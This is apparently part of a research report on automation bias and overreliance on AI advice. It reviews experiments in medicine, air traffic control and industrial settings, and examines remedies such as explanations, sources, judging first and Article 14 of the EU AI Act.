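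More experienced clinicians are usually better at resisting wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training strongly protected against wrong advice among 20 radiology residents who judged written cases.

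The most dramatic result, which is also the least reliable, comes from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians judged whether children in written case records had autism, with and without an AI aid. When the aid was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The published percentages imply that the trainees' figure comes from only four decisions.

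Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience relied less on the AI, which is a disadvantage when the AI is right. The group as a whole already ignored most of the advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. Experience may also protect clinicians less when the AI fails to mark something, because there is no mark for them to disagree with. The ten readers in the eye-tracking experiment worked in breast screening, but they still missed many more of the unmarked cancers with the AI's help than without it.

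## Do models made for older automation fit present-day AI?

Models made for older automation fit present-day AI well when it gives an operator a single alert or recommendation that the operator can check against separate evidence. They fit less well when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in free text. The models make four assumptions that may not hold as well for present-day AI: that a system's reliability is stable enough to learn, that the evidence behind its output is available, that the operator can judge this evidence, and that the output is something to accept or reject.

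Some present-day AI systems fit all of the older models. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes Aimee, a system that Britain's air traffic provider NATS is testing at Heathrow. It monitors many aircraft at once with panoramic cameras and flags possible conflicts to a controller. These flags are alarms to the controller, so the base rate of real conflicts and the number of false alerts should matter as much as they do for conventional alarms. The controller can check an alert by looking at the aircraft.

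### Can operators learn how reliable the AI is?

Operators need many uses to learn how reliable a system is. To be about 95% confident that it is wrong less than once in 100 uses, for example, they need about 300 uses without an error. An engineer who consults a language model 20 times a week needs 15 weeks to reach 300, so if the developer replaces the model every three months, she never reaches 300 with any one model. What she learned about the old model may also mislead her about the new one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should tell users about changes to a model so that users know when to adjust their expectations.

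A plant owner can avoid part of this problem by keeping one version of the model and testing any replacement before operators use it. Uneven accuracy is harder to manage. A language model may summarise a maintenance log well but get a flow calculation wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to predict how a model would do in one field from its successes and failures in another. If the engineer uses the model for five kinds of task, she needs about 300 error-free uses for each kind.

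Lee and See's concepts still apply to language models. A user should trust the model differently for each task (functional specificity) and adjust that trust when the model changes (temporal specificity). But a language model's weak spots may not follow any boundary that the user can see, whereas if a conventional aid works worse during start-up, operators can recognise when to trust it less.

Uneven reliability could have one advantage, since people in the 1993 flight simulation stayed more alert to failures when the automation's reliability varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a paper on military decisions, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern across research on automation bias. But people in the flight simulation could see on the engine gauges that the monitor had missed something. When a language model's errors read as smoothly as its right answers,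 users may not notice that its reliability varies.

Developers can also have the AI pass its least certain cases to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly but made no significant difference on the others. The paper interprets this gap as overreliance, but people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong did not fall with assistance (it was 19.3% without and 24.6% with). The assistance seems to have been of little use on those questions, rather than misleading people.

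### Is the evidence still available to check?

Pilots who receive a false fire warning can check it against their other instruments. But a language model may give an answer with no evidence, or with links that few people open. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people clicked on at least one source 22% to 28% of the time.

In one experiment, 208 online workers each considered eight factual claims, along with an AI's verdict and how certain it was. Some also saw a written explanation. The evidence was one click away on the same screen. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They overwhelmingly named the evidence as most useful, but used it less often when they had a written explanation. They still turned to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

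Using an explanation to decide whether to check the evidence works only if people can recognize bad explanations. An operator who does this will check least when a wrong answer comes with a convincing justification. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which trust draws attention away from raw evidence, but the experiment can't show that trust was the cause. The experiment also used fact-checking, which is not safety-critical, and participants had no other work to do at the same time.

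In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to make decisions using simulated data on machines, alarms and maintenance. Some managers explored the data on a dashboard of charts and filters, while others asked a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could retrieve the same data.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
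|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least complex | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Intermediate | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Most complex | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The clearest difference in the table is that managers were faster with the chatbot on the simplest task. Neither group was reliably more accurate overall. Managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but this advantage also shrank as the tasks became more complex. Figliè and colleagues suggest that complex tasks required chatbot users to remember earlier answers and verify claims whose basis they could not see, while a dashboard keeps many readings in view. Practice may also explain the pattern, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and managers may have needed the first one to learn the dashboard.

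After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act solely on information from the chatbot or dashboard. The two groups did not differ reliably, but managers with the chatbot were more willing than those with the dashboard to act after verifying the information with another tool. These ratings measure intended reliance, which is only a rough guide to behaviour. The experiment did not measure whether managers accepted or rejected individual pieces of advice. The managers were also sitting at a computer with time to think, unlike operators running a plant during a fault.

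### Can the operator judge the AI's answer?

Parasuraman and Manzey's model works best for operators who would recognise an error if they paid attention to the evidence. Nearly all the AutoCAMS students could diagnose the fault without an aid, so inattention was a plausible explanation for those who followed a wrong diagnosis. Inattention is a less plausible explanation when the AI does something the operator could not do alone.

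Some language model errors are easy to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The models made for older automation explain this kind of failure well, because the lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the cases but didn't.

The problem could be harder in chemical plants. *From Detection to Action* (2026) explores using language models to draft plans for recovering from faults, with a validation step before anything is carried out. *OperAItor* (2026), a similar proposal, acknowledges that such systems may identify the wrong fault or choose an unsuitable action. They may also propose an action that the plant can carry out but that is undesirable in its current state. To catch that last kind of error, an operator has to predict how the plant will respond, and rereading the gauges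 may not be enough.

*OperAItor* describes using a second language model as a judge, which can approve or reject a proposed action without a process simulator. The judge may catch some errors, but both models can make the same error about the plant. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had a similar weakness, because it compared two positions that had come to depend on the same compass and speed log. A simulator based on the physics of the process would be a more independent check, if it represents the plant accurately.

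Better AI will make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI output becomes more convincing. In the expected-value rule from the second section, the chance of an error (*p*) and the chance that checking exposes it (*d*) may therefore both fall. Checking less could then be the right policy, even though the operator would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. If a missed error could destroy the plant, its owners need another way to detect such errors.

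### What counts as relying on an open-ended answer?

A language model does not always give an answer that a person can accept or reject. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user is choosing between two options, and the model may give arguments for both, decline to recommend either, or recommend one for reasons the user rejects. If the user agrees with the model's argument but chooses the other option, it is unclear whether the user has relied on the model.

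A conversation also makes it hard to tell what users thought for themselves. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios and Guo and colleagues' measure both compare a person's first answer with the AI's. Someone who has discussed a problem with a chatbot for ten minutes may never have formed an independent first answer, because the chatbot's early replies can affect which causes the person considers.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much of an AI's output people keep and how its influence changes over a conversation. One possible measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Another compares the meaning of sentences or paragraphs.

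These measures show how much the AI influenced a person, but not whether the influence was excessive. Suppose a language model drafts a five-step plan for restarting a pump. Four steps are right, and the fifth opens the wrong valve. One operator deletes the fifth step, and another deletes a harmless first step. Both keep 80% of the plan, but only the second keeps the dangerous step. A third operator who carefully checks a plan with no errors and keeps all of it would score as the most reliant of the three.

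Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging whether reliance is appropriate by what happens afterwards. They define over-reliance as using the model and failing to achieve the desired outcome. This works for tasks that have no single right answer, but it is the outcome test applied over a longer period, and luck can still decide the result. An engineer who followed sound advice would count as over-relying if an unrelated power cut ruined the batch.

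Two of their suggestions are more useful for safety-critical work: recording whether people verify answers, and planting known errors to compare how often people rely on right and wrong output. A researcher could put the wrong valve in the plan for the pump, record whether operators open the plant diagram, and count how many catch the error. The experiment would still need a standard for how much checking is worthwhile, as experiments on older automation do.

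Nobody has good figures on how common overreliance on language models is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance increased as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total. However, the reports covered all kinds of AI, and the number of reports also depends on how much attention AI gets. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the general lack of evidence partly to a lack of suitable measures. This is a good reason to develop such measures, but it doesn't show that overreliance is widespread.

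### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an AI's explanations improved people's decisions, others in which they made no difference, and others in which they increased overreliance. Designers have long hoped that explanations would help people recognise an AI's errors, but people may trust an AI more simply because it gives an explanation.

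*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security software, summarises an earlier finding that may account for some of this variation. Explanations reduce overreliance when they make verifying the AI's answer easy compared with doing the task alone. In the expected-value rule, such an explanation reduces the time and effort a check takes (*c*) or makes the check more likely to expose an error. A fluent justification that does neither can still make the operator think an error is less likely, and the operator may then skip a check that was worth making.

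Sources may help people judge AI suggestions better than explanations do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Clickable sources encouraged people to rely on right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

There is less evidence from safety-critical work. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested explanations with 11 professionals, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 trainees at a French aviation school. The professionals had an average of 15 years' operational experience. A genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by repeatedly altering and combining candidates, recommended how to reroute aircraft in conflict. Such an algorithm is AI in a broad sense but very different from a language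 model.

Participants saw the recommended routes either alone or with a heat map that marked safe changes of course in green and dangerous ones in red. The heat map reduced mental workload, as estimated from brain activity, and made participants slightly more willing to use the tool. In interviews, however, the experts favoured the version without it, warning that it could clutter the display and hide critical information. Controllers also worried about relying too much on the AI and losing vigilance. Some, especially trainees, doubted their own solutions when the AI's differed.

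Cartocci and colleagues' hypotheses were about workload, acceptance and intention to use the system. Results on these measures cannot show whether a heat map that makes work easier also helps a controller spot a bad route. The rise in willingness to use the tool was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), with 21 participants. Professionals have taken part in recent experiments on AI advice in air traffic control, but the best evidence on how professionals respond when AI advice is wrong still comes from medicine.

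Controllers can also help decide what the AI should do. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers on which tasks they would delegate, when control should pass between them and the automation, and which explanations they needed. The resulting design limits the automation to supporting functions. Consulting operators in this way is a safeguard against what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, though people can misjudge which kind of help will improve their performance.

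### Does it help to judge before seeing the advice?

Another remedy requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar procedures cognitive forcing. In an early experiment on AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people make choices about nutrition. Kokje and colleagues report that forcing procedures reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alongside the advice from the start. Several procedures were analysed together, so it is hard to tell how well each one worked.

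*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether the order of judgment and advice matters. Trainee teachers in China chose a plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. One group judged each scenario before seeing a recommendation drafted with GPT-4, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading, and for those, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that judged first.

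When the recommendation was right, the odds of a correct decision were 0.82 times as high in the group that judged first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It could still matter in practice, because a working system should be right far more than half the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who see the recommendation first are right in 50% of cases when it is misleading and 80% when it is good. With Yan's odds ratios, judging first would raise the first figure to about 66% and lower the second to about 77%. Overall accuracy would then improve only if more than about 18% of recommendations were misleading, so a benefit found in an experiment with many misleading recommendations may disappear in practice.

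Kokje and colleagues used an AI with a more realistic error rate, which compared pairs of faces and was right 92.5% of the time. In their final experiment, 86 people recruited online decided whether each pair showed the same person. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer from the start. In another, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs and could change their own. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

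| Result | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with the wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Ended with the wrong answer when the AI was right | 6% | 4% |
| All answers correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The paper reports that overreliance fell when participants judged first. This seems to contradict the first row of the table, but the two results use different definitions of overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants made the same mistake on their own in about 26% of cases, so they never saw its answer. In another 12%, they started with the right answer and then gave it up. Only the 12% count as overreliance on advice, but all 38% ended in a wrong decision. These percentages are rough because the AI was wrong only three times per participant in each condition. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between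 the two conditions.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer did not help overall either. People asked for it in about 27% of cases, apparently when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong.

The form of a forcing procedure also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people think about a plan that an AI had produced for a writing task. People missed the most errors with the "WhatIf" version and the fewest with "Assumptions", though the effect was small.

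Some designs never show people the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who were shown wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it in 80%. The paper nevertheless reports higher accuracy for separate judgments than for showing advice. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people who hold on to their own answers reject good advice as well as bad. The method needs a second person, who would be available in many hospitals but perhaps not in a control room at night. Like showing advice only after a disagreement, it cannot catch a mistake that the person and the AI both make.

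None of these experiments on judging first involved safety-critical work. The closest clinical evidence is discouraging, because dermatologists who made their own diagnoses first then ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. Judging first also takes time. An operator could reasonably do it when making a diagnosis during steady operation, but in an emergency the delay might do more harm than the occasional wrong recommendation.

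### What can awareness of automation bias achieve?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article isn't in force for these systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments which took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

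Awareness of the risk can give an operator a reason to check a recommendation, but the operator still needs the evidence, time and knowledge to do so. Earlier experiments found that warnings alone did not prevent automation bias. Warnings do not change the task or most of the interface, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

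Awareness could even make decisions worse if operators respond with general suspicion. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone is right 80% of the time. If a warning leads her to reject one recommendation in ten at random and use her own answer instead, the share of right decisions falls from 95% to 93.5%. Her misuse falls by the outcome test because she accepts less of the wrong advice, but most of the recommendations she rejects are right.

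The other parts of Article 14 could do more if providers take them seriously. An overseer who knows that a fault-diagnosis system performs poorly during start-up can focus her checks on that period. She also needs readings that don't come from the system and a workload that leaves time to look at them. An override button is of little use if she can't tell when to press it. Providers could test all this before the duties apply by planting known errors in realistic cases and counting how many the overseers catch.
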